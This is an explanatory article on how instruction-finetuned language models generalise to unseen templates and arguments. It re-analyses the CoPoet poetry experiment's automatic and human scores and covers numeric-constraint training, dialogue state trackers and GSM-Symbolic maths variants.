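# How finetuned language models generalise to unseen instruction templates and unseen arguments

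## Instructions as templates and arguments

A large language model is a program that generates text by predicting it one small piece at a time. People mostly use these models by typing instructions, and developers prepare a model for this by finetuning it. After the model has learnt from a great deal of text, they train it further on example instructions with good responses. No set of examples covers everything users will ask for. How well a finetuned model handles requests outside the set is called generalisation, and it depends a good deal on what is new about the request.

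A *template* is the fixed wording of an instruction that states the task, with one or more slots to fill. An *argument* is the word, phrase, number or text that fills a slot. Chakrabarty, Padmakumar and He (2022) used this distinction in *Help me write a poem* to define the test conditions for a poetry-writing model, and it also applies to most short instructions.

| Instruction | Template | Argument |
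|---|---|---|
| Write a sentence about 'love' | Write a sentence about '…' | love |
| Write a sentence ending in 'fly' | Write a sentence ending in '…' | fly |
| Use at most 5 sentences | Use at most … sentences | 5 |

A limit on the number of sentences is usually attached to another request, as in "Explain how tides work. Use at most 5 sentences." It is a *verifiable constraint*, a requirement on the output that a program can check, here by counting sentences. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a popular benchmark built from 25 constraints of this sort. Some variants of these constraints differ in the argument (450 to 500 words, or 350 to 400) and others in the phrasing ("write" that many words, or "your response must contain" that many).

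Slots can hold more than single words. For a dataset of paired sentences, *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Webson, Raffel and colleagues, 2021) gives the template "If {Premise} is true, is it also true that {Hypothesis}?", whose two slots each take a sentence. The paper treats a template as a function, which Sadrieh (2026) writes out in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*. A template T takes a raw example, with input X and label Y, and returns an instruction x and an expected response y, so that T(X, Y) = (x, y). Applying several templates to one example is an easy way to produce instructions with the same content but different wordings.

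The boundary between template and arguments is less obvious in instructions that people wrote freely. In *FineInstructions*, Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026) used a model to turn about 18 million real user queries into templates by replacing each span that referred to a specific entity or scenario with a slot. Some of the templates have more than ten slots. In an instruction such as "Write a sad sentence about 'love'", "sad" could be part of the template or an argument. Whether an instruction counts as having a new template therefore depends partly on where the researcher drew the boundary.

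### From pretraining to finetuning

In *pretraining*, a model learns to predict each next token (a word or a fragment of one) in an enormous body of text. The resulting base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of the prompt "What is the capital of France?", which a base model might follow with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, since lists of questions are common in text. A finetuned model answers that the capital is Paris.

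*Supervised finetuning* (SFT) produces this change by training the pretrained model to reproduce given responses to given instructions. The objective is the same as in pretraining, next-token prediction, but as Lambert explains, developers normally leave the instruction's own tokens out of the loss, so that the model learns to produce responses and not to imitate users' questions. For an instruction x and a response made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the loss is

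L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

which is small when the model gives each correct token a high probability, given the instruction and the tokens before it. The instruction enters the formula as a single string, x. Nothing in it marks off "Write a sentence about" from "love". If the model comes to treat the two parts separately, it has picked that up from regularities across many examples, and the training loss can fall without it.

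A second method, *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), which *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced under that name, trains the model on its own responses instead of giving it example responses to copy. A program checks whether each response meets the requirement. Responses that pass receive a fixed reward and the rest receive none, and training makes responses like the rewarded ones more likely.

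(Developers also speak of a "chat template", the markup that separates the user's turn from the model's. It is the same for every instruction, and it has nothing to do with templates in the sense used here.)

### What can be new about an instruction

Suppose that a finetuning set contains just four instructions, each with a suitable response:

- Write a sentence about 'love'
- Write a sentence about 'rain'
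- Write a sentence ending in 'fly'
- Write a sentence ending in 'stone'

A template or an argument is *unseen* if it does not appear in the finetuning data. The template and the argument can each be seen or unseen, so there are four kinds of test instruction.

| | Seen argument | Unseen argument |
|---|---|---|
| **Seen template** | Write a sentence ending in 'love' | Write a sentence about 'harbour' |
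| **Unseen template** | Compose a line on the theme of 'love' | Compose a line on the theme of 'harbour' |

The top left cell can still test generalisation, even though the model has met both parts. Two templates and four arguments make eight possible instructions, and training covered four of them. The other four are *new combinations*, in which the template and the argument each occurred in the finetuning data but never together. Chakrabarty and colleagues built their easiest test condition from such combinations and made sure that no test instruction also occurred in training.

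A model can fail even in the easiest cell. For example, finetuning could teach it to end a sentence with 'fly' or 'stone' whenever an instruction mentions that word, and to use 'love' and 'rain' wherever they fit. This habit ignores the template but produces correct responses to all four training instructions. The instruction "Write a sentence ending in 'love'" would expose it. "Write a sentence about 'fly'" may well not, because a sentence that ends in 'fly' also contains the word, and a simple program for checking a sentence's subject looks only for the word. The test results therefore depend on which combinations the experimenters choose and how they score the responses.

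It is harder to tell which column an instruction belongs in when its argument is a number. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, trained a model on sentence limits between 20 and 40 and tested it on limits between 1 and 20. "At most 5 sentences" then has an unseen argument in the sense that 5 never filled that slot in training. If 5 had filled a slot in another training template, such as one asking for a number of bullet points, the same test instruction would be a new combination. Common words raise the same problem. A long, specific phrase such as 'beauty without virtue', Chakrabarty and colleagues' example of an unknown argument, raises it much less, though 'beauty' may still have appeared on its own in training.

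The bottom row of the table hides a larger difference, because a template can be new in three quite separate ways.

An unseen instruction may be a *paraphrased template*, which is new wording for a task that finetuning already covered. The four training instructions already cover the task in "Compose a line on the theme of 'love'", so the model only has to connect the new wording with that task. Whether two wordings ask for the same thing is a matter of judgement. Chakrabarty and colleagues count "Write a sentence that contains the word" as a paraphrase of "Write a sentence about", but a sentence about love need not contain the word 'love'.

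An unseen instruction may combine requirements that the model learnt one at a time. "Write a sentence about 'love' and ending in 'fly'" is one such *compositional instruction*. Every phrase is familiar, and the difficulty is meeting both requirements in one response. Some requirements cannot be met together, or can be met only absurdly. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a limit of five paragraphs combined with a demand for fewer than 20 words. They used a language model to find illogical prompts and removed them, while Pyatkin and colleagues kept a list of constraints that conflict. Without such checks, a test of composition would count impossible requests as failures of the model.

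A template may also state a requirement that finetuning never covered in any wording. One example is "Write a sentence that does not contain the word 'love'", which is especially difficult because every training response to an instruction with 'love' in it contained the word. Pyatkin and colleagues wrote 58 new constraints for their benchmark, IFBench, including one that requires two statements for every question. The model has no trained response pattern for such requirements, so it has to work out the behaviour from the instruction's wording, using what it learnt elsewhere, mostly in pretraining.

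These are different abilities, and a model could have one without the others. A single success rate for "unseen templates" that combines them would be hard to interpret, because a low figure might mean that the model does not recognise a familiar task in new words, or that it recognises the task but cannot count statements and questions.

Generalisation to new instructions became an explicit goal of finetuning in 2021. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) rewrote 62 research datasets as instructions and finetuned a large model on them, a method they called instruction tuning. They grouped the datasets into twelve clusters by task and tested the resulting model, FLAN, only on clusters they had kept out of its finetuning. *Introducing FLAN* (Bosma and Wei, 2021) explains that they held out whole clusters because training on one question-answering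 dataset might help with another and skew the result. FLAN outscored OpenAI's larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model had worked examples in the prompt. Bosma and Wei concluded that a model trained this way becomes good at following instructions in general. That conclusion goes beyond their tests, which covered only standard research tasks. In models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, the same finetuning also worsened results on held-out tasks. Webson and colleagues likewise held out four tasks when they trained a model called T0, and also asked whether more varied wording in training made a model less sensitive to wording.

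### Unseen in finetuning, perhaps not in pretraining

"Unseen" refers to the finetuning data because that is the part of the training data that experimenters in this field usually control and can search. The word 'harbour' is missing from the four toy instructions, but it appears many thousands of times in any model's pretraining data. If a finetuned model handles 'harbour' badly, the finetuning is therefore a more likely cause than unfamiliarity with the word. Good performance on 'harbour' may be partly due to pretraining.

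The same is true of templates and whole tasks. Webson and colleagues point out that many websites consist of trivia questions followed by their answers, which directly train a model to answer questions from memory. They checked the pretraining corpus for leaked data from the tasks they held out. Patel and colleagues deliberately put instructions into pretraining. They match their 18 million templates with ordinary documents, fill the slots from those documents, and pretrain a model from scratch on only the resulting instructions and answers. The model therefore sees a vast range of templates before any finetuning, so a template missing from a later finetuning set would be unseen by the definition above but might still be familiar to the model.

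*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) uses a stricter notion of an unseen instruction. It calls an instruction "supported" if pretraining ever paired it with the intended task, and "unsupported" if the probability of such a pairing was zero. One of its examples is "revert" in the Indian English sense of "reply", so even a common word can be an unsupported instruction. The definition is clean, but applying it to a real model requires knowing what was in the pretraining corpus, which outsiders cannot inspect for most commercial models. Experiments therefore mostly rely on the finetuning-based definition, which is weaker but easier to check.

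### Success rates and drops

Experimenters usually compare the cells of the table by *success rate*, the share of test instructions that the model's outputs satisfy. Every template therefore needs a success condition. For "Write a sentence ending in 'fly'", the condition is that the last word is 'fly'. When a prompt contains several requirements, experimenters can measure either the share of prompts in which the response met every requirement or the share of individual requirements met. Zhou and colleagues report both, and on the same GPT-4 responses the first was 76.9% and the second 83.6%. A response that meets two of three requirements scores zero on the first measure and two thirds on the second, so compositional instructions look harder on the first.

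The *in-domain success rate* is the success rate on test instructions whose templates and arguments come from the same source as the training data. *Out-of-distribution* instructions here are those with new templates, new arguments or both. Researchers express the fall in success rate from in-domain to out-of-distribution instructions in two ways that are easy to confuse.

If a hypothetical model satisfies 80% of in-domain instructions and 60% of those with unseen arguments, its *absolute drop* is 80 − 60 = 20 percentage points. Its *relative drop* is the absolute drop divided by the starting value, 20 / 80 = 25%, which is the share of its original successes that it has lost. The relative drop is never smaller than the absolute drop, because the starting value is at most 100%, and for a given absolute drop it grows as the starting value shrinks. A weaker model that fell from 40% to 20% would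 also have an absolute drop of 20 points, but its relative drop would be 50%. The first model's decline looks larger when measured by failures, because its failure rate doubles from 20% to 40%, while the weaker model's rises by only a third, from 60% to 80%. If a report says that success "fell by 25%" from 80% without specifying which drop it means, success could have fallen to 60% or to 55%.

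## The CoPoet experiment: a poetry model tested on known and unknown instructions

Chakrabarty and colleagues separated templates from arguments because users of CoPoet, their system for helping people write poems, could ask for any subject in any wording. Testing only familiar instructions would have given little evidence of how the system would handle such requests. The user types an instruction such as "Write a simile about 'cake'", the system offers five candidate lines, and the user accepts or edits one, or ignores them all. The models date from 2022 or earlier, so their success rates are now mainly of historical interest. The design is still a good example of how to test different kinds of novelty separately, and the results show how much a measured drop in performance can depend on the scoring.

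### Turning poems into instructions

No existing collection paired poetry instructions with matching lines, so the researchers generated instructions from existing lines of poetry. For each line, they used rules to choose a template and fill its slot from the line. For example, "Am I exalted here unto that glory" became the response to "Write a poetic sentence ending in 'glory'". In subject instructions, the slot held a noun phrase from the line. In rhyme instructions, it held a random word that rhymed with the line's last word, found using the CMU Pronouncing Dictionary, a list of English words with their pronunciations. A line ending in 'grace' could therefore answer a request for a rhyme with 'replace'. In instructions to continue a poem, the slot held the previous line.

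This produced 873,574 pairs of an instruction and a poem line, with 808,180 used for training and the rest for validation. Constraints on words (the subject, the first or last word, the rhyme) made up 94.5% of the pairs. Similes, metaphors and onomatopoeia together made up about 1%, and haiku another 1%. The researchers also varied the wording, for example by replacing "Write" with "Generate". Only one training template was compositional, asking for both a subject and a last word.

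The rules took subjects and last words from the lines themselves, so these arguments always appeared word for word in the training response. The model therefore had hundreds of thousands of examples of copying an argument into a line.

### Models and test sets

The researchers finetuned three models on these pairs. Two were versions of T5, a pretrained model from Google, with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters, and the third was a 3-billion-parameter version of T0. They called the 11-billion-parameter model T5-11B-poem. For comparison, they used T0pp and InstructGPT without finetuning them on poetry. T0pp is a version of T0 trained on 49 datasets that included no explicit creative writing. InstructGPT is a 175-billion-parameter OpenAI model trained on a wide range of human-written instructions. They prompted InstructGPT either with the instruction alone (zero-shot) or with the instruction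 preceded by 26 training pairs chosen to cover every template (few-shot).

They wrote 242 test instructions and checked each by hand. The paper's "known" and "unknown" mean seen and unseen in the finetuning data.

- *Known template, known argument* (82 instructions): new combinations.
- *Known template, unknown argument* (82 instructions): unseen arguments in familiar wording.
- *Unknown compositional template* (78 instructions): two requirements joined in a way that training did not include, such as a first word and a last word, or a metaphor with a given ending.

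A program scored the outputs against a success condition for each type of instruction.

| Instruction type | Success condition |
|---|---|
| Subject | The line contains the requested subject |
| Start or end | The first or last word matches the requested word |
| Rhyme | The last word rhymes with the requested word according to the CMU dictionary |
| Simile or metaphor | The line contains the subject and a comparator (a word such as 'like') |
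| Haiku | The text has 15 to 19 syllables and contains the subject |

The paper lists no condition for onomatopoeia or for continuing a poem. The models chose each token at random from the five most likely, so the same instruction could produce different lines. The researchers ran each model five times and averaged the success rates.

### The automatic scores

T5-11B-poem satisfied 73.2% of the new combinations but only 35.8% of the instructions with unseen arguments, a drop of 37.4 percentage points, or 51% in relative terms. Few-shot InstructGPT fell less, from 46.6% to 32.4%, a drop of 14.2 points, or 30%. Finetuning had given T5-11B-poem, the much smaller model, a lead of almost 27 points on new combinations, but the lead shrank to about 3 points with unseen arguments.

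Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that finetuning on one narrow task damaged some of what T5 had learnt in pretraining. InstructGPT's results provide a rough check on this. InstructGPT was not finetuned on CoPoet's data, so apart from the 26 examples in its prompt, the "known" arguments were no more familiar to it than the "unknown" ones. Its fall of 14 points must have some other cause, such as harder instructions, stricter scoring or chance. If the same cause lowered T5-11B-poem's score by 14 points, the remaining fall of about 23 points could be due to finetuning. The estimate is rough because the two models differ in size, in pretraining and in where they started.

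T5-11B-poem also had the best average on compositional instructions, though the paper plots these scores without giving the values. The finetuned 3-billion-parameter models did worse than few-shot InstructGPT, whose prompt contained no compositional examples. The researchers took this as a sign that smaller models overfit to the templates they are finetuned on.

### What human raters found

The automatic conditions were not always accurate, so the researchers also asked crowd workers to judge lines from T5-11B-poem and few-shot InstructGPT. Each worker saw an instruction with one line from each model and answered whether each line adequately satisfied the instruction. Three workers judged each pair, and the researchers used the majority answer.

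According to these raters, T5-11B-poem satisfied 86.2% of the new combinations, 92.5% of the instructions with unseen arguments and 77.6% of the compositional ones, while InstructGPT satisfied 76.9%, 86.5% and 55.2% respectively. The raters found InstructGPT more fluent on all three sets and had no strong preference about which model was more creative.

InstructGPT's typical error on compositional instructions was to include both arguments but put them in the wrong place. When asked for a verse that contained 'soul' and ended with 'yellow', it wrote "My soul is as yellow as the sun on a summer day". T5-11B-poem scored 22.4 percentage points higher than InstructGPT on these instructions, a difference equal to 29% of T5-11B-poem's score or 41% of InstructGPT's. The paper's introduction instead gives the margin as 28%.

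The drop on unseen arguments has disappeared from these figures. Both models did slightly better with unseen arguments than with seen ones.

### Why the two results conflict

Much of the conflict comes from how the researchers chose the lines. They drew five outputs from each model for each instruction and used the automatic test to pick the best, choosing at random if several passed. Raters therefore judged a model's best attempt out of five, while the automatic scores describe an average attempt.

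If each of the five outputs independently has probability p of passing the test, all five fail with probability (1 − p)⁵, so at least one passes with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁵. For T5-11B-poem with unseen arguments, this is 1 − 0.642⁵, or about 89%. A program that discards failed outputs can therefore make the model look reliable even though most of its outputs fail.

| Model and test set | Automatic score, average output | Best of five, if independent | Raters |
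|---|---|---|---|
| T5-11B-poem, new combinations | 73.2% | 99.9% | 86.2% |
| T5-11B-poem, unseen arguments | 35.8% | 89.1% | 92.5% |
| Few-shot InstructGPT, new combinations | 46.6% | 95.7% | 76.9% |
| Few-shot InstructGPT, unseen arguments | 32.4% | 85.9% | 86.5% |

The calculation comes close to the raters' figures for unseen arguments but fails for new combinations. There it predicts at least one passing line for almost every instruction, yet the raters rejected 14% of T5-11B-poem's lines and 23% of InstructGPT's.

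The assumption behind the calculation is also too generous, because some instructions are harder than others, and a model that fails an instruction once will probably fail it again. In the extreme case, where the model either always or never succeeds on a given instruction, picking the best of five would not help. The true best-of-five rate for T5-11B-poem therefore lies between 73.2% and 99.9% for new combinations, and between 35.8% and 89.1% for unseen arguments. The raters' 86.2% for new combinations is within the range, but their 92.5% for unseen arguments is above the top of the range, and the true rate was probably well below the top. So unless chance played a large part, the raters accepted some lines that the program had failed.

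The raters' verdicts were noisy, with all three agreeing on whether a line satisfied the instruction only 52.2% of the time. The majority said yes about 79% of the time, averaged over both models and all three test sets. If each rater had ignored the lines and said yes at random 71% of the time, the majority would have said yes just as often, and all three would have agreed in about 38% of cases. The real raters agreed more often than that, but not by enough to treat their verdicts as the correct answers.

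The experiment did not include human judgements of one randomly chosen output per instruction, so neither set of figures establishes how often a reader would find T5-11B-poem's ordinary output acceptable when the argument was new.

### Did the automatic test penalise unseen arguments?

The unseen argument 'beauty without virtue' has three words, while its seen counterpart is just 'beauty'. A poet could write a good line about beauty without virtue and never use that exact phrase. If the program required the phrase, it would fail that line, and it would make this mistake more often with long arguments than with short ones. For example, the paper pairs "Write a simile about 'making someone feel desired'" with the line "I want to make you feel like a flower near a hummingbird", which a strict search for the phrase would reject.

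Slides from a talk by Padmakumar, in *Collaborative Creative Writing*, break the automatic scores down by type of instruction.

| Instruction type | Items (seen / unseen argument) | T5-11B-poem (seen → unseen) | Few-shot InstructGPT (seen → unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | 51 / 31 | 92% → 81% | 96% → 74% |
| Rhyme | 14 / 11 | 79% → 36% | 71% → 18% |
| Simile | 6 / 9 | 67% → 33% | 67% → 56% |
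| Metaphor | 5 / 7 | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| Haiku | 5 / 7 | 20% → 71% | 40% → 43% |

These numbers do not match the published ones. Weighted by the number of items, T5-11B-poem falls from 84% to 68%, a drop of 16 points compared with 37 in the paper, and the slides list 65 instructions with unseen arguments where the paper has 82. The slides don't explain the difference. The figures come from backup slides that no reviewer checked, and most rows are based on only a few items, so they are better evidence of where the failures occurred than of how many there were.

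The simile scores fit the idea that word-matching was too strict. Every simile that T5-11B-poem wrote for an unseen argument contained a comparator, but only a third also contained the subject in the form the program searched for. The model could evidently still write a simile. It may have paraphrased the subject or strayed from it, and the scores can't be used to tell which. Metaphor scores show no such drop, so unseen arguments did not always make the model or the matching fail.

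Scores fell furthest on rhymes, possibly in part because of how the lines were checked. CoPoet's researchers used a software library called Pronouncing, and its documentation, *Pronouncing API Reference*, says that the rhyme function may return an empty list for a word that is not in the dictionary. If the scoring program relied on that function, no line could have passed when the word was missing. The rhyme arguments in training all came from the dictionary, but an unseen word might not be in it. The paper does not list the words, so this is only a possibility. InstructGPT's scores on rhymes fell even more steeply, which suggests that something besides CoPoet's finetuning made these items harder.

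The breakdown also shows that whether the finetuned model lost more on unseen arguments depends on the mix of instructions and on what the program checked. Apparently, 22 of the subject instructions with seen arguments also specified the last word, compared with only two of those with unseen arguments. T5-11B-poem, which had been trained on that combination, satisfied 95% of the 22, while InstructGPT satisfied 18%. If the program ignores the last word, InstructGPT falls from 86% to 62%, a bigger drop than T5-11B-poem's, but if the last word counts, it falls only from about 65% to about 60%. The uneven share of last-word instructions may also explain why raters liked InstructGPT's lines better when the arguments were unseen.

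### How much could be chance

A test set of 82 instructions is small. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats test questions as a random sample from a much larger pool, so the standard error of a success rate p measured on n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n). For T5-11B-poem, this gives 4.9 points for new combinations and 5.3 for unseen arguments. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, 7.2 points. The approximate 95% confidence interval for the drop, 1.96 standard errors either way, is 23 to 52 points.

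InstructGPT's drop of 14.2 points has an interval of about 15 points either way, which just includes zero. The finetuned model's extra loss of about 23 points has an interval from 3 to 44. These intervals are probably somewhat too wide, because averaging over five runs removes some noise that the formula includes. But instructions that share a template tend to succeed or fail together, which would make the true uncertainty larger.

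CoPoet's published error bars measure the spread of scores over five runs on the same instructions. The paper offers them as a remedy for its small test sets, but as Miller explains, repeated sampling reduces only the noise within each question. It does not reduce the uncertainty from which 82 instructions the researchers happened to write.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, add that the usual intervals are too narrow for small test sets. In their simulations with 100 questions, 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which is more accurate when samples are small or rates are close to 0% or 100%. The Wilson interval for T5-11B-poem's automatic score is 63% to 82% on new combinations and 26% to 47% on unseen arguments. These ranges are far apart, so the drop in the automatic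 score is unlikely to come from chance in which items were chosen.

The Wilson intervals for the human ratings are 77% to 92% and 85% to 96%. They overlap a good deal, so the apparent improvement on unseen arguments may well be noise. The raters may also have judged fewer than 82 instructions, since neither 86.2% nor 92.5% matches a whole number out of 82. Even so, a real 37-point drop in what the raters judged would almost certainly have shown up in their ratings.

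### What the test sets leave out

None of the three sets combines a paraphrased template with known arguments, though a user might write such an instruction. The training data included several wordings for the same task, but the researchers did not hold any out for testing, so the experiment cannot show whether that variety helped the model with unseen wordings.

The compositional set uses new templates but does not control for whether the arguments are familiar. A failure on "starts with the word 'Maybe' and ending in 'void'" could come from the new combination of requirements or from an unfamiliar word, and the paper does not report scores that would distinguish these causes. Many of the compositions are also similar to the one in training. Three of the four examples printed in the paper require a particular last word, as the trained composition did, so success on them may not extend to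 less similar combinations.

The unseen-argument set has a similar weakness because it mixes new words with long phrases. Isolating the effect of novelty would require seen and unseen arguments of the same length and difficulty.

Finally, every requirement in the test sets had appeared in training in some wording. In an appendix, Chakrabarty and colleagues mention "very preliminary experiments" in which InstructGPT did better than their finetuned model on completely unseen instructions, but they give no figures. If the result held up, the finetuned model would be the worse choice for such instructions, despite scoring best on all three test sets.

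### The user study

The researchers then had people write poems with T5-11B-poem. Fifteen of fifty crowd workers passed a qualification test and wrote 50 four-line poems with CoPoet. Qualified writers also wrote 50 poems on the same titles without it. Those who used CoPoet rated it 4.3 out of 5 on average, both for following instructions and for being helpful. Other crowd workers preferred the poem written with CoPoet in 57% of the pairs, but with only 50 pairs, this result is compatible with no preference.

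The writers gave about seven instructions per poem. Requests for the next line were the most common, at 36.8%. Another 87 instructions, almost 24% of the total, were compositional, meaning that they combined two requirements. Chakrabarty and colleagues divide these into a topic with a rhyme (15.2% of all instructions), a topic with a last word (5.8%) and a first word with a last word (3.0%). Training had included essentially the same combination of a topic and a last word, so the other two types, about 18% of all instructions, used combinations the model had not seen.

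CoPoet's interface displayed the instruction templates next to the poem, including compositional ones such as a topic with a rhyme, so these shares don't show what poets would ask for unprompted. Users could write their own instructions, but almost all the instructions they gave used the displayed templates or combinations of them. The study therefore contains hardly any instructions that depart from the training wording, and the score of 4.3 is little evidence of how well the model would have handled them. The score also comes from a setting in which users saw five suggestions at a time and could ignore the bad ones.

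The researchers showed users a menu of templates to teach them what the model could do, because some users in an earlier pilot had been unable to write effective instructions. The failed requests from that pilot would have been better evidence about unfamiliar wording than anything in the main study, but the paper does not report how many there were or what the users asked for.

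## A familiar template with a new argument

CoPoet's automatic scores fell when the arguments were unseen, but the unseen arguments were also longer, and different templates required the model to do different things with them. Other experiments come closer to isolating the effect of a new argument. To compare them, we need to define the condition exactly and consider what the model has to do with the argument.

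### What counts as an unseen argument

An instruction meets the condition if its template appears in the finetuning data with other arguments, but its own argument never fills a slot in any template there. Two arguments count as the same only if their full text matches. This rule is easy to apply, but it groups together arguments that are new to very different degrees. The four toy instructions asked for sentences about 'love' and 'rain' and sentences ending in 'fly' and 'stone'. Some additions to them show the range.

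The phrase 'love in the rain' is unseen, although 'love' and 'rain' each filled the same slot during training. The model now has to treat them as one subject, but it might instead write about love in one clause and rain in the next.

A synonym such as 'affection' is also unseen, but how new it is depends on the template. In "Write a sentence about 'affection'", most of what the model learnt from 'love' should carry over. In "Write a sentence ending in 'affection'", the similarity in meaning doesn't help, and a sentence that ends in 'love' is wrong.

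A rare English surname such as 'Cholmondeley' (pronounced "Chumley") is probably uncommon in the pretraining data too. A failure on this name, unlike one on 'harbour', could therefore easily come from either pretraining or finetuning.

When the argument is a number, its distance from the trained values also matters. Suppose training included sentence limits from 20 to 40 but skipped 22. Limits of 22 and 5 are then both unseen, but a response that suits a limit of 21 also suits 22, whereas a limit of 5 requires a shorter response than any limit in training required. A result for "unseen numbers" therefore means little unless the researchers also state whether the numbers fell inside or outside the trained range.

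Finally, a word can occur in a training response without filling a slot in an instruction. A model trained to write 'harbour' in a sentence about rain has had some training in producing that word. Researchers who want a stricter test have to search the responses as well as the instructions for the word.

### Copying, knowing and obeying

Some templates only require the model to copy the argument. It can follow "Write a sentence ending in 'Cholmondeley'" without knowing anything about the name, as long as it reproduces the letters in the right place. Models write in tokens, and a rare name usually takes several. If a name takes six tokens and the model gets each one right with probability 0.98, it gets the whole name right with probability 0.98⁶, or about 89%, compared with 98% for a common word that is a single token. When the model fails, it typically misspells the argument or replaces it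 with a more familiar word, and a program can catch both errors by comparing strings.

Other templates require knowledge about the argument. For "Write a line that rhymes with 'Cholmondeley'", a line ending in 'comely' would work, because the name is pronounced 'Chumley', which can't be guessed from its spelling. A model that had never connected the spelling with the pronunciation might offer 'freely'. Practice at rhyming other words would not help much, because the model lacks a fact about this particular name. These errors are also harder to catch, since the line may be fluent and the checker needs to know the same fact. If the task were to write a sentence about the Cholmondeley family, the model could invent a history for them and still pass a program that looks only for the name.

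An argument can also be a parameter that the model has to obey. In "Explain how tides work. Use at most 5 sentences", the number 5 need not appear in the response, but it should limit the length. A model may have learnt to write about 15 sentences whenever an instruction contains a sentence limit. It could then copy the number 5 and do sums with it correctly, but still write about ten sentences too many. The same response would satisfy a limit of 20, so the problem is visible only when someone tests a lower limit.

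Many instructions make more than one demand on the model. In a maths problem, for example, it has to copy the numbers correctly and then calculate with them. A drop in performance on unseen arguments can therefore have several causes, even when the template stays the same.

### Numbers outside the trained range

Pyatkin and colleagues tested whether a model follows constraints containing numbers outside its training range. They started from an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model that had already gone through supervised finetuning and then training on preferred responses. They trained it further by RLVR on constraint templates, so it had certainly been finetuned on the test's wording. Only the values in the slots differed between training runs.

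In one run, the training values came from ranges that did not overlap with the test ranges, such as sentence limits of 20 to 40 in training and 1 to 20 in testing. In another, training and testing used the same ranges. In a third, the training ranges included the test ranges and extended beyond them. The model trained on disjoint ranges scored consistently lower on IFEval than the other two. The model trained on wider ranges did about as well as the one trained on the same ranges, and often better.

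All the runs used the same test, so harder test items cannot explain the gap. If the runs used equal numbers of prompts, the model trained on the wider range saw fewer examples within the test range, yet it performed no worse. This suggests that the model learnt something general about how to use the number, rather than just a separate response for each value.

The size of the gap is less clear, because Pyatkin and colleagues report these results only as curves of the overall IFEval score. Some IFEval constraints have no variable to change, which would dilute any effect. The test values were unseen only in the RLVR stage. Earlier finetuning data may have included small sentence limits, in which case a model trained without them might do worse.

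There is also a problem with "at most" constraints. When every limit in training is between 20 and 40, a model that always writes 15 sentences receives the full reward each time. Nothing in training pushes it to take the number into account. On test limits drawn evenly from 1 to 20, the same habit would succeed only when the limit was 15 or more, which is 6 times out of 20. When training includes the small limits, the habit fails often enough for RLVR to discourage it. (Always writing a single sentence would satisfy every limit, but it would fail whenever the prompt also demanded, say, at least 972 words, as one of the paper's examples does.)

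So the disjoint range may have hurt performance partly because it taught the model less about the constraint, not only because the test numbers were new. Training on odd limits from 1 to 19 and testing on even ones would remove this difference. If the gap disappeared, choosing training values that force the model to use the number would matter more than covering every value.

### Unseen values in dialogue systems

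Developers of dialogue systems faced the same problem before instruction tuning existed. A restaurant-booking system uses a *dialogue state tracker* to record what the user wants in slots, such as the type of food. The slots stay fixed while the values change, so a new cuisine is a new argument in a familiar template.

Older dialog state trackers picked each value from a fixed list. A tracker that can only choose between 'Italian' and 'Chinese' will get 'Eritrean' wrong every time, and more training on the same list would not help. As *Zero-shot Generalization in Dialog State Tracking through Generative Question Answering* (2021) explains, trackers that generate text can produce values that were never on any list.

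*Pointer networks* fill a slot by copying words from the user's message, so in principle they can handle any value the user types. *A Robust Data-Driven Approach for Dialogue State Tracking of Unseen Slot Values* (2019) tested one on the food slot in a modified version of DSTC2, a standard dataset. But the pointer network did worse on food types that hadn't appeared in training than on those that had, where it did well. The paper's own tracker did about equally well on both.

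The pointer network may have made these errors because it had learnt to recognise particular food words and made too little use of their position in the sentence. The phrase "I'd like some … food" marks the value whatever the word is, but a system can do well on seen values without learning this. An unfamiliar slot cannot explain the errors, because the network had been trained on the slot used in the test.

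The 2019 paper also describes a limitation that affects rare names. StateNet, an earlier tracker, could handle an unseen value only if the value already had a pretrained embedding (a list of numbers representing a word's meaning). Common words missing from the training dialogues have one, but a restaurant's invented name might not, and StateNet could not handle the name in that case.

Current language models build rare words out of smaller tokens, so they do not face that barrier. They do a similar task when they fill in *function calls*, which are structured commands to other software, such as a booking request with a name and a time. The results for small trackers built around 2019 are weak evidence of how often current models get those values wrong, but they show that a system able to copy any value can still copy familiar ones more reliably.

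### Maths problems with new names and numbers

The best-known tests of new arguments in fixed templates use school maths. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of maths word problems, into templates. One original question lists 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings, and asks how many bouncy balls bring the total to 62 toys. The answer is 14. The template replaces the names and numbers with slots, and conditions on the values keep the answer sensible. Filling each template 50 times gave 5,000 new questions.

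The researchers tested 25 models on these questions, with eight worked examples in the prompt and no finetuning on the templates. GSM8K is public, so some models may have been trained on the original questions, perhaps with their answers. If a model was, its results compare instructions it had seen in full with the same templates containing new arguments. Otherwise, both sets of questions are new to it.

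For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was on the high side of the range of scores on the new ones. New numbers lowered accuracy more than new names did. The accuracy of GPT-4o, the strongest model whose results the paper plots in detail, hardly dropped. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the original questions were in some models' training data, and argued more broadly that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data rather than reason logically.

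The experiment used common names of people, foods and currencies, so the small effect of changing them does not show that a model would perform equally well with a rare name like 'Cholmondeley'. Mirzadeh and colleagues cite earlier work by Razeghi and colleagues (2022), who found that performance correlated with how often terms appeared in the training data.

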